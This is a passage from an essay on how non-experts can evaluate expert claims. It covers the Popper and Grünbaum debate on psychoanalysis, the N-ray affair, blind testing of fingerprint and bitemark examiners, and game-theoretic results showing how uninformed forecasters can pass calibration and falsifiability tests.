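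Freud had little interest in evidence from outside the consulting room, even when it supported him. In 1934 the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig wrote to him about experiments on repression, in which people tended to forget tasks they had failed at. Freud answered that he could not put much value on such confirmation, because his theory already rested on a wealth of reliable observations that made it independent of experiments. He added that the confirmation could "do no harm". The same reasoning would have let him ignore an unfavourable experiment, and it left the theory resting on observations that only analysts could make.

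### Popper's charge and Grünbaum's answer

Popper's best-known criticism of Freud compares a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who gives his life trying to save the child. According to Popper, a Freudian can explain both equally easily. The first man suffered from repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex (in Freud's theory, a boy's desire for his mother and rivalry with his father), while the second had achieved sublimation, redirecting the same impulses towards something admirable. Popper concluded that no human behaviour could contradict the theory.

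Popper was also unimpressed by appeals to clinical experience. In 1919 he described a child's case to Alfred Adler, a former follower of Freud with a rival theory. Adler explained the case at once, though he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

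Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thought Popper had criticized psychoanalysis for the wrong fault. His main work on the subject is *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, sets out Grünbaum's replies to Popper's drowning example. Some men drown children and others rescue them, so a good psychological theory should be able to explain both. Popper also invented the example instead of taking it from Freud's writings, and a single example cannot show that nothing would contradict the theory.

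Grünbaum's most important answer to Popper is that a theory needs initial conditions to make a prediction, and the Freudian in Popper's story invents them. He can explain either act only because he is free to decide, after seeing it, which man was repressed and which had sublimated. If he had to establish this beforehand from independent evidence, he could be wrong. Popper would have had to show that Freud's theory permits this kind of invention more than physics does, and Grünbaum found no such argument in Popper's work.

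Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher, had made a different criticism in 1959. He found Freud's theory so loosely worded that nobody could tell by logic alone what followed from it, which left such questions to "some privileged authority". An outsider would then need insiders' help even to find out what the theory predicts. Another philosopher, John Hospers, replied that Freudian hypotheses do have definite consequences, but they take the form "if *p*, then *q* or *r* or *s*". For example, unconscious hostility to one's father may show itself in several ways. As long as the list of ways is finite, a patient who shows none of them counts against the hypothesis. This reply is fair if someone writes the list down before examining the patient, but Nagel's criticism holds if analysts can keep adding to it.

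Freud sometimes admitted that evidence counted against his theories, as Grünbaum showed from Freud's writings. In 1897 he gave up the theory that hysteria comes from sexual abuse in childhood, partly because it implied that such abuse was far more common than he could believe. In 1909 he accepted that the life history of a patient known as the Rat Man contradicted his earlier account of obsessional neurosis. In 1915 he met a young woman who seemed to be paranoid but showed no sign of the repressed homosexual attachment his theory required. He wrote that he must either give up the theory or conclude that her suspicions were true. After a second interview he found the attachment he was looking for in her feelings about an older woman at work, and he kept the theory.

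The 1915 case shows that Freud could name an observation that would refute his theory, which is enough to make it falsifiable, but it also shows why people remained suspicious. The philosopher Frank Cioffi argued that being refutable in principle was not enough, and that Freud's procedures were designed to avoid finding a refutation. According to Cioffi, Freud at first accepted evidence that others could check, such as how children behaved or whether patients recovered. When that evidence went against him, he said that only material from the analytic session, interpreted by a trained analyst, was reliable. Grünbaum thought Cioffi had misread Freud, and that evidence mattered more to Freud than Cioffi allowed. Even if Cioffi was wrong about Freud, he was right that a theory can be refutable in principle while its supporters use methods that avoid refuting it.

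### The tally argument

Grünbaum thought psychoanalytic theory was testable but that the evidence for it was poor. He used a supposed cold remedy to show why. Suppose somebody drinks large amounts of coffee every day for two weeks and his cold goes away. We would expect this if coffee cured colds, but it is hardly evidence that coffee does, because colds also go away in people who drink none. Without a comparison group, a thousand such recoveries would be no better as evidence. Similarly, analysts could report any number of patients who fitted the theory without giving much reason to believe it.

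Psychoanalysts had the additional problem that they might be putting ideas into their patients' heads. Freud raised this objection himself in a 1917 lecture. He admitted that patients' attachment to the analyst made them open to suggestion, and summed up the difficulty as "what is advantageous to our therapy is damaging to our researches". He answered that an analyst can easily talk a patient into accepting a false theory, but this changes only the patient's opinions and leaves the illness as it was. He argued that the patient recovers only if the analyst's ideas "tally with what is real in him".

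From this remark Grünbaum reconstructed what he called the tally argument:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give a neurotic patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of the illness.
2. No patient overcomes a neurosis without this insight.
3. This patient has overcome a neurosis through psychoanalysis.
4. So the analyst's interpretations of this patient were correct.

Not every interpretation along the way has to be correct, since Freud held that an analyst's mistaken guesses drop out as the analysis proceeds.

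Grünbaum called the argument brilliant, and it would have been useful to outsiders. A patient's husband cannot judge whether her fear of horses comes from a repressed memory, but he can see whether she is still afraid of horses. If patients recover only when their analysts are right, recovery is public evidence for interpretations that outsiders cannot assess directly. Freud, however, asked outsiders to trust insiders about the argument itself. He introduced it by saying that anyone who had carried out analyses himself would be convinced that suggestion could not work in the way his critics feared.

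### Recovery without insight

The tally argument fails if any patient recovers without psychoanalytic insight, and many apparently do. Freud conceded that neuroses sometimes clear up without treatment. In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck claimed that about two-thirds of neurotic patients recover without it, and that no adequate study showed psychoanalysis doing better. Critics objected to his use of one figure for every kind of neurosis, and he later agreed that researchers should compare treated and untreated patients with the same diagnosis.

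Other treatments raise the same problem. Behaviour therapists treat a phobia by gradually exposing the patient to what he fears, without looking for repressed causes. Grünbaum read the studies available by the early 1980s as showing that most kinds of psychotherapy helped, and that behavioural treatments did at least as well as the others. Psychoanalysts answered that removing a symptom without treating its cause would lead the patient to develop another. This prediction could be tested, and researchers who followed patients after behaviour therapy found little sign of new symptoms replacing the old ones.

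Even if psychoanalysis did better than no treatment, its success might have nothing to do with insight. Grünbaum called a treatment an "inadvertent placebo" if it contains none of the active ingredients that both therapist and patient believe it has. A patient may improve because she expects to, or because somebody listens to her sympathetically for an hour a day. Freud and his early colleague Josef Breuer had tried to exclude this possibility in the 1890s. They reported that each hysterical symptom disappeared when the patient recalled the event that had started it, and argued that suggestion would have removed all the symptoms together. Grünbaum admired the attempt but pointed out that doctor and patient had concentrated on one memory and one symptom at a time, so suggestion could also have removed the symptoms separately.

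Without the tally argument, Freud had no good answer to the objection about suggestion. Grünbaum found evidence that analysts could influence a patient's free associations, her agreement with interpretations she had first rejected, and her memories of early childhood. The American psychoanalyst Judd Marmor had noticed in 1962 that patients tended to produce material that confirmed their own analyst's theories, whichever school the analyst belonged to. The observers at Würzburg and Cornell had likewise tended to find what their professors expected. Publishing every session would not solve this problem, because outsiders would still need to know what the patient would have said to a different analyst.

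### Could the patient be the judge?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a different qualified witness, the patient. He argued that psychoanalysis is unlike natural science because an interpretation is confirmed when the patient recognises her own life in it and is freed by doing so. He did not treat her rejection of an interpretation as decisive, because it could mean either that the interpretation was wrong or that her resistance was too strong.

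Grünbaum replied that Freud had never given patients this authority and in 1937 had defended an analyst's right to keep an interpretation that the patient denied. Grünbaum also doubted that patients are good judges of what caused their illness or cured it, citing a 1977 review in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour by guessing. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy* (Hurlburt, 1990) describes one of the experiments they discussed. Experimenters gave insomniacs dummy pills and told them the pills would cause a racing heart and other symptoms of sleeplessness. The insomniacs reported falling asleep faster on those nights, but none of them thought the pills had made any difference, and they offered other plausible explanations.

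Other researchers later failed to repeat the sleep result, which weakens this experiment as evidence. Hurlburt also thinks Nisbett and Wilson generalised too far, since none of their studies asked people simply to describe a moment of experience as it happened. His objection does little to help psychoanalysis. A patient who says "I am frightened" is describing her experience, but one who says "I was ill because I had repressed my anger at my father" is making a claim about causes over a period of years, using a theory she learned from her analyst.

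### Replies to Grünbaum

Some of Grünbaum's critics thought he had been too generous to Freud. *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?* (2022) argues that Freud's tally argument is no more sophisticated than a modern evangelist's reasoning, and that it matters less in Freud's work than Grünbaum claimed. The comparison is a good one, because a preacher can also say that only the true faith could have saved a drunkard from drink, and then treat the man's sobriety as evidence for the faith.

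Greenwood (2022), in *Freud's 'Tally' Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy*, interprets Freud more charitably. On this reading, Freud took a risk by stating what should follow if the psychoanalytic explanation of a cure is right, although he never established that these consequences hold. Greenwood thinks the argument still points to a distinction researchers often neglect, between testing whether a therapy works and testing a theory of why it works.

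The American philosopher Thomas Nagel questioned Grünbaum's standard of evidence in the 1990s, arguing that Freud had extended the ordinary way we understand one another. Without running a controlled experiment, we often infer that a man is jealous because jealousy would make sense of what he does. Grünbaum answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that, even apart from the question of tests, Freud's own arguments and evidence fail to support his theory of repression. Nagel's comparison works better for simple motives than for Freud's general claims about what causes neurosis. If we suspect that a man is jealous, both we and his friends can check that against what he does next week.

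Some analysts tried to get better evidence from the consulting room. Marshall Edelson, a psychoanalyst at Yale, argued that careful studies of single patients could test Freudian hypotheses against their rivals. Lester Luborsky, a psychologist in Philadelphia, used recorded sessions to compare what patients said just before a symptom appeared with what they said at other times. Recordings let people other than the analyst examine the material, and a comparison within one patient is much better evidence than a collection of striking examples. Such a study may show that a symptom tends to follow a certain topic, but it is harder to show that a repressed childhood conflict caused the illness.

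### What outcome trials can show

Researchers have since run many controlled trials of psychodynamic therapy, a descendant of psychoanalysis that is usually shorter and less intensive. In 2017 Christiane Steinert and colleagues pooled 23 randomised trials with about 2,750 patients and found the therapy roughly as effective as other established treatments. Longer treatment has some support too. In 2015 Peter Fonagy and colleagues published a London trial of 129 people whose depression had resisted earlier treatment. All received their usual care, and one group also received eighteen months of psychoanalytic therapy. Two years after the therapy ended, 30 per cent of that group were in at least partial remission, compared with about 4 per cent of the others.

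These results answer Eysenck's charge that no adequate study showed a benefit, but they do not support the tally argument. If cognitive behavioural therapists get equally good results without uncovering repressed conflicts, Freudian insight is not necessary for recovery. The London trial compared extra therapy with no extra therapy, so it cannot separate the effect of the interpretations from the effect of eighteen months of regular attention.

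A trial can test the theory more directly by changing one part of the treatment. In Norway, Per Høglend and colleagues randomly assigned a hundred patients to a year of psychodynamic therapy with or without interpretations of how they related to the therapist. The two groups did about equally well overall, but patients with a history of poor relationships gained more with the interpretations. This suggests that the interpretations help some people, but it does not show that they are true. The British psychoanalyst Edward Glover had already warned in 1931 that inexact interpretations might also make patients feel better. To find out whether truth matters, researchers would have to compare true interpretations with false ones, and know which were which without relying on the analyst or the patient.

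In *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum (1986) concluded that any good evidence for Freud's main doctrines would have to come from well-designed studies outside the consulting room, and that researchers had barely begun such studies. He suggested testing Freud's claim that repressed homosexuality is necessary for paranoia. If the claim is true, paranoia among men should become rarer as the taboo on homosexuality weakens. An epidemiologist who had never been in analysis could count the cases, but psychiatrists would have to diagnose paranoia in the same way throughout the period, which would be hard to ensure.

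## Testing insiders by their results

An outsider can use a blind test to check many skills she doesn't have herself. She gives insiders a series of cases to which she knows the right answers, and hides those answers until the insiders have committed to their own. For example, someone with no ear for music can test a friend who claims perfect pitch, as long as the piano keys are labeled and the friend's back is turned. A psychoanalyst's interpretations are harder to test, because nobody could mark them right or wrong without relying on the analyst or the patient.

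### The missing prism

In 1903 René Blondlot, a well-known physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation and named it N-rays after the city. Nearly everything seemed to give them off. In *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, Hines lists green wood and metal soaked in ether or chloroform as exceptions, and counts at least thirty papers that confirmed the discovery within a year. Observers looked for the rays indirectly, by sitting in a dark room and watching a faint spark or a strip of phosphorescent paint, which they said brightened slightly when N-rays fell on it.

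The brightening was hard to see, and Blondlot told observers to take in the light as an impressionist painter takes in a landscape, without staring at it. He warned that this required practice and that some people never managed it. Many skilled physicists elsewhere saw nothing, but by Blondlot's standard they might have been bad observers.

Robert Wood, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, went to see for himself in 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints. His hosts showed him a spark that they said dimmed whenever someone put a hand in the path of the rays. Wood saw no change, and they told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then suggested that they watch the screen and say when he moved his hand into the path. They never got it right, and they reported the screen brightening and dimming while his hand was still.

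The next experiment used an aluminium prism, which supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. An observer moved a thin phosphorescent line across this spectrum and located its bright points to within a tenth of a millimetre. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark and, according to MIT Libraries (2011), put it in his pocket. The observer kept finding the bright points in the same places.

A real spectrum would have disappeared when Wood removed the prism. The observers' reports did not change, so N-rays bending through the prism could not have caused them. Earlier critics had said only that they saw nothing, so Blondlot's supporters could blame the critics' eyesight. They could not dismiss Wood's evidence this way, because it came from observers whom everyone at Nancy considered competent.

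Wood showed that these observers would report N-rays whether or not any were there. Such reports made up nearly all the evidence for N-rays, so his result was enough to ruin the case for them. Hines concludes that Wood had proved that N-rays do not exist, but that goes further than what Wood showed.

Blondlot's group had photographs in which the spark looked brighter with N-rays than without. But the photographer shifted the plate back and forth by hand every five seconds, and he knew which side was being exposed with N-rays. Wood thought the photographer might be holding the plate a fraction of a second longer on the side he expected to be brighter. Wood proposed a test with two identical-looking sealed aluminium screens. One would contain wet paper, which was said to block N-rays, and the other dry paper. One person would change the screens and keep a record, while another took a dozen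 or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place.

Blondlot never accepted a test of this sort. When a French journal offered him one with sealed boxes in 1906, he declined, saying the phenomena were too delicate. By then few people were still interested. The historian Mary Jo Nye found that after Wood's letter the French Academy received only one more paper confirming N-rays.

### How many trials are enough?

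Wood also asked his hosts to tell, from the glow on the screen, whether he had placed the prism with its edge to the left or to the right. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing has a one in eight chance of getting all three wrong, and the same chance of getting all three right, so three trials on their own were too few to either discredit or vindicate the observers.

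Twenty trials are much more informative. If an observer answers each question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least 15 correct answers is

$$P(X \ge 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

For a guesser, *p* is 0.5 and the sum is about 2 per cent. For an observer who is right 90 per cent of the time, the sum is about 99 per cent. A tester who sets the pass mark at 15 will therefore rarely pass a guesser or fail an observer this accurate, even if she knows nothing about the subject.

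But she will fail most people who have only a slight skill. An observer who is right 60 per cent of the time scores 15 or more only about 13 per cent of the time. She needs more trials to detect him reliably. With 200 trials and a pass mark of 115, guessers still pass about 2 per cent of the time, but he passes nearly four times in five. A failed test counts against the level of skill it could have detected. Insiders who claim a 90 per cent success rate cannot explain a failure by saying that their true rate may be 60 per cent without giving up their original claim.

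People can also pass by luck. Suppose that 10,000 people claim an unusual skill, and that 100 of them are right 90 per cent of the time while the rest are guessing. About 99 of the skilled people pass the twenty-trial test, but so do about 205 guessers, so about two out of three people who pass have no skill. Retesting those who pass leaves about 98 skilled people and only about four guessers.

### Fingerprints and bitemarks

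Courts have long relied on examiners who say that a fingerprint from a crime scene came from a particular person. The crime-scene print is often smudged or incomplete, and examiners use trained judgement to decide whether it matches a clean print on file. Jurors can look at both prints and still be unable to tell whether the examiner is right. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked a print from the Madrid train bombings to an American lawyer, and a committee at its laboratory then recommended a large test of examiners' accuracy.

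Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, tested 169 practising examiners on a pool of 744 pairs of prints. They had collected the prints under controlled conditions, so they knew that 520 pairs came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar prints from other people. Each examiner received about 100 pairs and could declare a match, rule one out, call the comparison inconclusive or reject the crime-scene print as unusable.

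The examiners declared six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of about 0.1 per cent. They wrongly ruled out a match much more often, in 7.5 per cent of comparisons of prints from the same finger. Eighty-five per cent of them made this second mistake at least once, although 65 per cent had said they were unaware of ever having made it since their training, so their own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Years of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy either.

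No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's decision would probably have caught all six errors. This is a better reason to seek a second opinion than expert agreement alone, because Ulery and colleagues could check that the second opinion corrected errors instead of repeating them.

Some examiners kept their error rates low by seldom reaching a definite conclusion. On prints from the same finger, examiners reached one in 15 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the examiner. An examiner who calls every hard case inconclusive makes few mistakes but is little help to a court, so a tester has to count inconclusive answers as well as errors.

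Courts should not assume that the 0.1 per cent rate applies to real cases. Most of the examiners were volunteers, and all of them knew they were taking a test. The FBI, which had made the Madrid mistake, paid for the research. About two-thirds of the pairs each examiner saw were true matches. In a search of a large database, most candidates did not leave the print, so a larger share of declared matches would be false. In another American test, of 109 examiners, the false-match rate was 3 per cent before a second examiner checked the results and zero afterwards. Even so, a defence lawyer can use these measured error rates without having the examiners' skill.

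Bitemark examiners, dentists who compare marks on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth, have much weaker evidence behind them. In 1987 two of them testified against Steven Chaney, a Texan accused of murder, and one put the chance that someone else had made the mark at "one to a million". A juror said afterwards that the bitemark had decided the matter. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint No. 15.07* (2016) records that the witness who gave that figure later withdrew his testimony, and that Chaney left prison in 2015 after 28 years.

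Freeman and Pretty (2015) tested a much simpler judgement, with no suspect involved, in *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*. They showed dentists certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO) photographs of 100 injuries without any background information, and asked whether each injury was a human bitemark, suggestive of one, or not one. Of the 103 dentists they contacted, 39 answered every question. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, which counted 38 complete responses, the dentists were unanimous on only four injuries and reached 90 per cent agreement on eight.

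Freeman and Pretty had no answer key, so they could measure only how much the dentists agreed. Agreement would not have shown that the dentists were right, since the observers at Nancy agreed that they saw N-rays, which do not exist. Disagreement is more informative, because if half of a group says that an injury is a bitemark and half says that it is not, an outsider can tell that half of them are wrong without knowing which half. Some of the disagreement was milder, because a dentist who answered "suggestive" may have differed from a colleague only in caution.

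Fingerprint examiners often disagreed too, and were unanimous on fewer than half of the pairs. But Ulery and colleagues could compare the examiners' definite answers with the truth, and most were correct. Researchers have also tested bitemark comparison against known answers, using bites in wax and on pigs. A 1975 study, listed in an exhibit to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's report, found that bites on pig skin identified the biter less reliably than bites in wax. A draft review by NIST, the American government's standards institute, covered more than 400 sources and found a lack of support for three of the field's basic premises, including that skin reliably records the pattern of a person's front teeth. A more realistic test would use real cases in which DNA from saliva on the wound had identified the biter.

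The bitemark study also came out late. The Texas Forensic Science Commission blamed the delay on political and organisational pressure within the ABFO and called the resistance to publishing a breach of professional duty. It recommended that Texas courts stop admitting bitemark comparison until examiners have clear criteria and have passed proper tests of their skill. Freeman became president of the ABFO that month, and its members removed the terms "biter" and "probable biter" from their guidelines.

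### What a blind test needs

A blind test is only as reliable as the answers used to score it, so the opinion of senior insiders is not good enough. The tester can set the correct answers herself, as Wood did when he held the prism, or wait for a better source, as a hospital does when it compares X-ray readings with what surgeons later find.

The test cases should also resemble real work. Easy cases make insiders look more skilled than they are, and artificial ones may be unfair to them, as Weber complained when his critics fed electrical pulses into gravitational-wave detectors. It is best to mix test cases into ordinary work so that insiders can't tell which cases are tests. Ulery and colleagues thought this ideal but doubted that many fingerprint laboratories could manage it, because most of them handle physical evidence and must document everyone who touches it.

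The tester must not let insiders choose who takes the test or which results she sees. If fifty guessers take the twenty-trial test, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will pass, so a group that presents only its best performer may be presenting a lucky guesser. Relying on volunteers can mislead in a less obvious way, because people who doubt their own ability tend not to volunteer. Deciding beforehand what will count as an excuse also helps. The observers at Nancy mentioned fatigue only after they had failed, though it might really have ruined their performance.

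Even a perfect score supports only the claim that the insider can tell the cases apart. If Wood's hosts had been right about the prism twenty times out of twenty, they might have been hearing him set it down on the table. He would have needed another test that ruled out sound before he had any reason to believe in N-rays. Blind tests are no use for claims that have no known answers to score against, such as the meditator's claim that the self is an illusion.

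### Passing without knowing anything

A tester can check claims about the future by writing down what an economist or a weather forecaster predicts and waiting for the outcome, apparently without needing access to the forecaster's methods. But game theorists have found that this kind of test can fail badly against someone who has no knowledge and is trying to pass.

One common test is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which he gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for his other forecasts. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, he can achieve this by forecasting a 30 per cent chance every day. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, not even the local average, can pass a calibration test by choosing his forecasts partly at random, whatever the weather.

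Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that under certain conditions no test can reliably screen out bluffers. Suppose that a test ends after a fixed number of outcomes, and that anyone who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then a bluffer who knows nothing can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the outcomes, by choosing a theory at random with odds that depend on the test.

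A forecaster can pass some tests without knowing anything. Suppose a tester is about to draw one ball from an urn that holds balls of up to ten colours. The forecaster must state the probability of each colour, and he fails if the ball has the colour he named as least likely. An expert who has looked inside the urn passes at least 90 per cent of the time, since the least likely of ten colours cannot have a probability above 10 per cent. A bluffer rolls a ten-sided die to decide which colour to call least likely. Whatever colour the ball is, the die had a one-in-ten chance of picking it, so he also passes 90 per cent of the time. He has to choose at random, because if he always named blue and every ball were blue, he would be certain to fail.

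Most tests are more complicated than this, and the bluffer's odds are harder to find. Sandroni proved that they exist by using the minimax theorem, a result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The argument goes as follows:

1. Imagine a game between the bluffer and an opponent, whom game theorists call Nature. The bluffer chooses a theory, Nature chooses the sequence of outcomes, and the bluffer wins if he passes the test.
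2. Suppose first that Nature must reveal the odds *P* with which the outcomes will be chosen. The bluffer then announces *P*. Since *P* is now the truth, he passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
3. So for every choice of odds by Nature, the bluffer has a reply that wins with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
4. According to the minimax theorem, it makes no difference who moves first in such a game, provided that both players can randomise and some technical conditions hold.
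5. So the bluffer can move first. There is one random way of choosing a theory that wins with a probability of at least 1 − ε against every possible sequence.

In symbols, let *V*(*P*, ζ) be the probability of passing when the outcomes follow *P* and the bluffer draws his theory from the distribution ζ. Then

$$\max_{\zeta}\,\min_{P}\,V(P,\zeta) \;=\; \min_{P}\,\max_{\zeta}\,V(P,\zeta) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon$$

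The right-hand inequality is step 3, and the equality is step 4. (In more general versions the bluffer's guarantee may fall short of 1 − ε, by an amount he can make as small as he likes.)

Sandroni's result does not apply to the twenty-trial test, which a guesser passes only 2 per cent of the time, because that test breaks his condition. Suppose a tester sets the prism by tossing a coin, and an honest physicist says that the chance of "left" is 50 per cent each time. The physicist has announced the true probabilities but will fail, because the tester requires at least 15 correct answers. She can catch bluffers because she also fails honest people who have nothing definite to say. A tester who meets Sandroni's condition has to pass those people, and a bluffer can exploit that.

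In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) worked out how much a tester gains by giving up this promise. If she knows that one of two theories is true and can distinguish them from the data, a bluffer's chance of passing is little better than even, as in a single trial with the prism. She can also reject theories that too often forecast near-even odds, and require the expert's theory to make the actual outcomes many times more probable than coin-tossing would. Then, for every random strategy the bluffer might use, there is some truth under which he will probably fail.

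Other researchers found similar solutions. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, require the expert to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. Someone who knows the true process can do this if the process can be learned from data, but a bluffer cannot fake it. *Claim Validation* (2014) deals with experts who remain sceptical about general claims however much evidence they see. Such experts can evade rejection, but a tester can catch them by requiring them to accept claims that have enough evidence.

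Waiting longer helps less than one might expect. Some tests catch bluffers if the data never run out, but Olszewski and Sandroni proved that a bluffer can choose any date in advance, even one a thousand years away, and be almost as sure as an honest expert of not failing the test by then. Bluffing is even easier when the bluffer has to give only the next day's probabilities, instead of a complete theory at the start. Eran Shmaya proved in 2008 that he can then pass practically any test a mathematician could define, even one that never ends.

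### Paying for falsifiable theories

In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) applied this reasoning to Popper's criterion. A tester, Alice, pays an expert, Bob, a reward for a falsifiable theory and fines him if the data later contradict it. She hopes the fine will deter Bob if he knows nothing. They showed that it will not, however small the reward and however large the fine, even if Bob judges every plan by its worst possible outcome.

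In the urn example from Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 working version, Alice requires Bob to declare at least one colour impossible, which makes his theory falsifiable. Suppose the reward is £100, the fine is £900 and there are ten colours. An ignorant Bob rolls a ten-sided die to choose which colour to call impossible. He has a one-in-ten chance of paying the fine, so he expects to make £100 − £90 = £10, whatever is in the urn.

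Alice could raise the fine to £1,100. Bob would then expect to lose £10 and would decline, but so would an honest expert who had looked inside and found equal numbers of every colour. An expert will accept regardless of what the urn contains only if the reward is at least a tenth of the fine, and a bluffer would accept those terms too. Requiring Bob to rule out three colours instead of one would not help, because the honest expert would then need a larger reward.

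With more data, the fine can be as large as Alice likes. Suppose she is going to watch an endless series of coin tosses. Bob picks a sequence of ten heads and tails at random and announces that the first ten tosses will not produce it. He picks another sequence for the next eleven tosses, another for the twelve after that, and so on for ever. His theory is falsifiable at every stage, since the next forbidden sequence could always turn up. But the chance that any of them ever does is at most

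$$\frac{1}{2^{10}}+\frac{1}{2^{11}}+\frac{1}{2^{12}}+\cdots=\frac{1}{512}$$

If the fine is more than 512 times the reward, he can start with longer sequences.

Popper would have had little respect for this theory, because it prohibits almost nothing. Still, each theory that Bob might announce can be refuted, as Olszewski and Sandroni accept, and will be if the forbidden sequence appears, so the result does not show that falsifiability is meaningless. But Alice cannot infer that Bob knew anything from the fact that his theory is falsifiable or that it has survived.

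They did find a contract that works, using Popper's swans. Alice pays Bob a small sum for any theory about the colours of the swans she will see. From his theory she calculates a number *m* so large that, if the theory is right, she is very unlikely to see at least *m* white swans in a row from the start and then one of another colour. She fines him heavily if that happens. An informed Bob accepts because he knows the risk is tiny. A bluffer cannot protect himself by choosing a theory at random, because however he randomises, a long enough run of white swans followed by one of another colour would get him fined for nearly any theory he might pick. But this deters him only if he worries about the worst case. If he thought such a long run unlikely, he would take the money.

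Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) defended falsifiability differently, arguing that it can identify worthless theories if an informed expert can acquire further information. In the urn example, the £1,100 fine drove away an expert who knew that all ten colours were equally common. Suppose he can learn more about the draw, perhaps by watching how the balls settle, and find a colour that has only a 1 per cent chance of coming out. His expected fine falls to £11, so he makes £89 less whatever it cost him to find out. The bluffer still expects to lose £10. Alice can therefore set terms that attract only people who can learn something about the draw, provided that learning it costs them little enough. Real experts can usually acquire more information. A geologist who is unsure about a site, for example, can drill another hole before she commits herself.

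### Bluffers outside the theorems

Few real bluffers could use Sandroni's strategy. A bluffer can know that the right odds exist without knowing what they are, and Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra have described a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if he could also solve very hard computational problems. Keeping the test secret is also a sensible precaution. Olszewski and Sandroni found that a bluffer who must commit himself before learning which test the tester has chosen cannot be sure of passing, unless he knows the probability of her choosing each test.

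The theorems also apply to a tester who has only one expert, but in practice she can often find a second. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, the tester can usually identify him by checking whose forecasts gave the actual outcomes a higher probability. The uninformed expert does well only if his forecasts are close to the informed expert's, and then the tester loses little by listening to him.

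A tester in these models can only wait for outcomes and compare them with the forecast, whereas Wood could change the apparatus. He did not have to worry that his hosts had found a clever random strategy, because he could alter the cause and see whether their reports followed. An outsider who can choose the cases is in a much stronger position than one who can only watch, but economists and earthquake forecasters can seldom offer that opportunity.

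In ordinary life, bluffers are more likely to be vague than to guess at random. A pundit who says that a market "could well fall" has given no probability or date, so no later price can prove him wrong. An outsider should first ask him for a forecast precise enough to be wrong. If he makes many such forecasts, on questions where better-informed people would not just say fifty-fifty, and cannot choose afterwards which ones to publish, a good track record is one reason to trust him.

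## Deciding whom to believe without the expertise

A patient whose two doctors disagree about an operation may have to decide this week. She cannot follow the studies they cite and has no time to test either doctor on cases with known answers, so she can only judge the doctors themselves. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

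### Insiders take things on trust too

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the American philosopher John Hardwig argued that experts, like the patient, mostly have not seen the evidence for what they believe. His example is a short 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists had spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups then sifted 300,000 interesting events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. One of the physicists told Hardwig that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

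Scientists also have to rely on one another. Rolin's *Trust in Science* cites a later paper by Hardwig to explain that gathering and analysing evidence is often too slow or too expensive for one scientist. Most physicists also accept the results they cite without repeating the experiments, so experts are often laymen even within their own field.

Hardwig described this dependence with a formula: *B* has good reasons to believe that *A* has good reasons to believe that *p*. He thought this could make *B*'s belief in *p* rational, even if *B* could never understand *A*'s reasons. Otherwise we would have to say that the more a society knows, the less rational its members' beliefs become. But he denied that *B* has any evidence for *p* itself, because the case for *p* is no stronger after *B* hears about *A* than it was before. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this and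 counts a good reason to trust an expert as evidence. That seems right, since a falling barometer is evidence of rain even for someone who doesn't know how barometers work.

According to Hardwig, a rational layman usually defers to experts. He can raise objections, but he has to let the expert decide whether they are any good. He may refuse to defer if he has reason to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Such personal criticisms matter more from a layman than from another expert, who can test the argument instead. If the best experts disagree, the layman must suspend belief or pick a side on a basis he admits is not rational. A patient can hardly suspend belief about her operation, so this advice doesn't help her much.

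### A proof that few people can follow

Even in mathematics, outsiders may need to judge people instead of arguments. Falsifiability in Popper's sense is not the issue, because no observation could contradict a theorem. But one bad step is enough to invalidate a claimed proof, and only a few people in the world may be able to check the steps, even though in principle anyone can.

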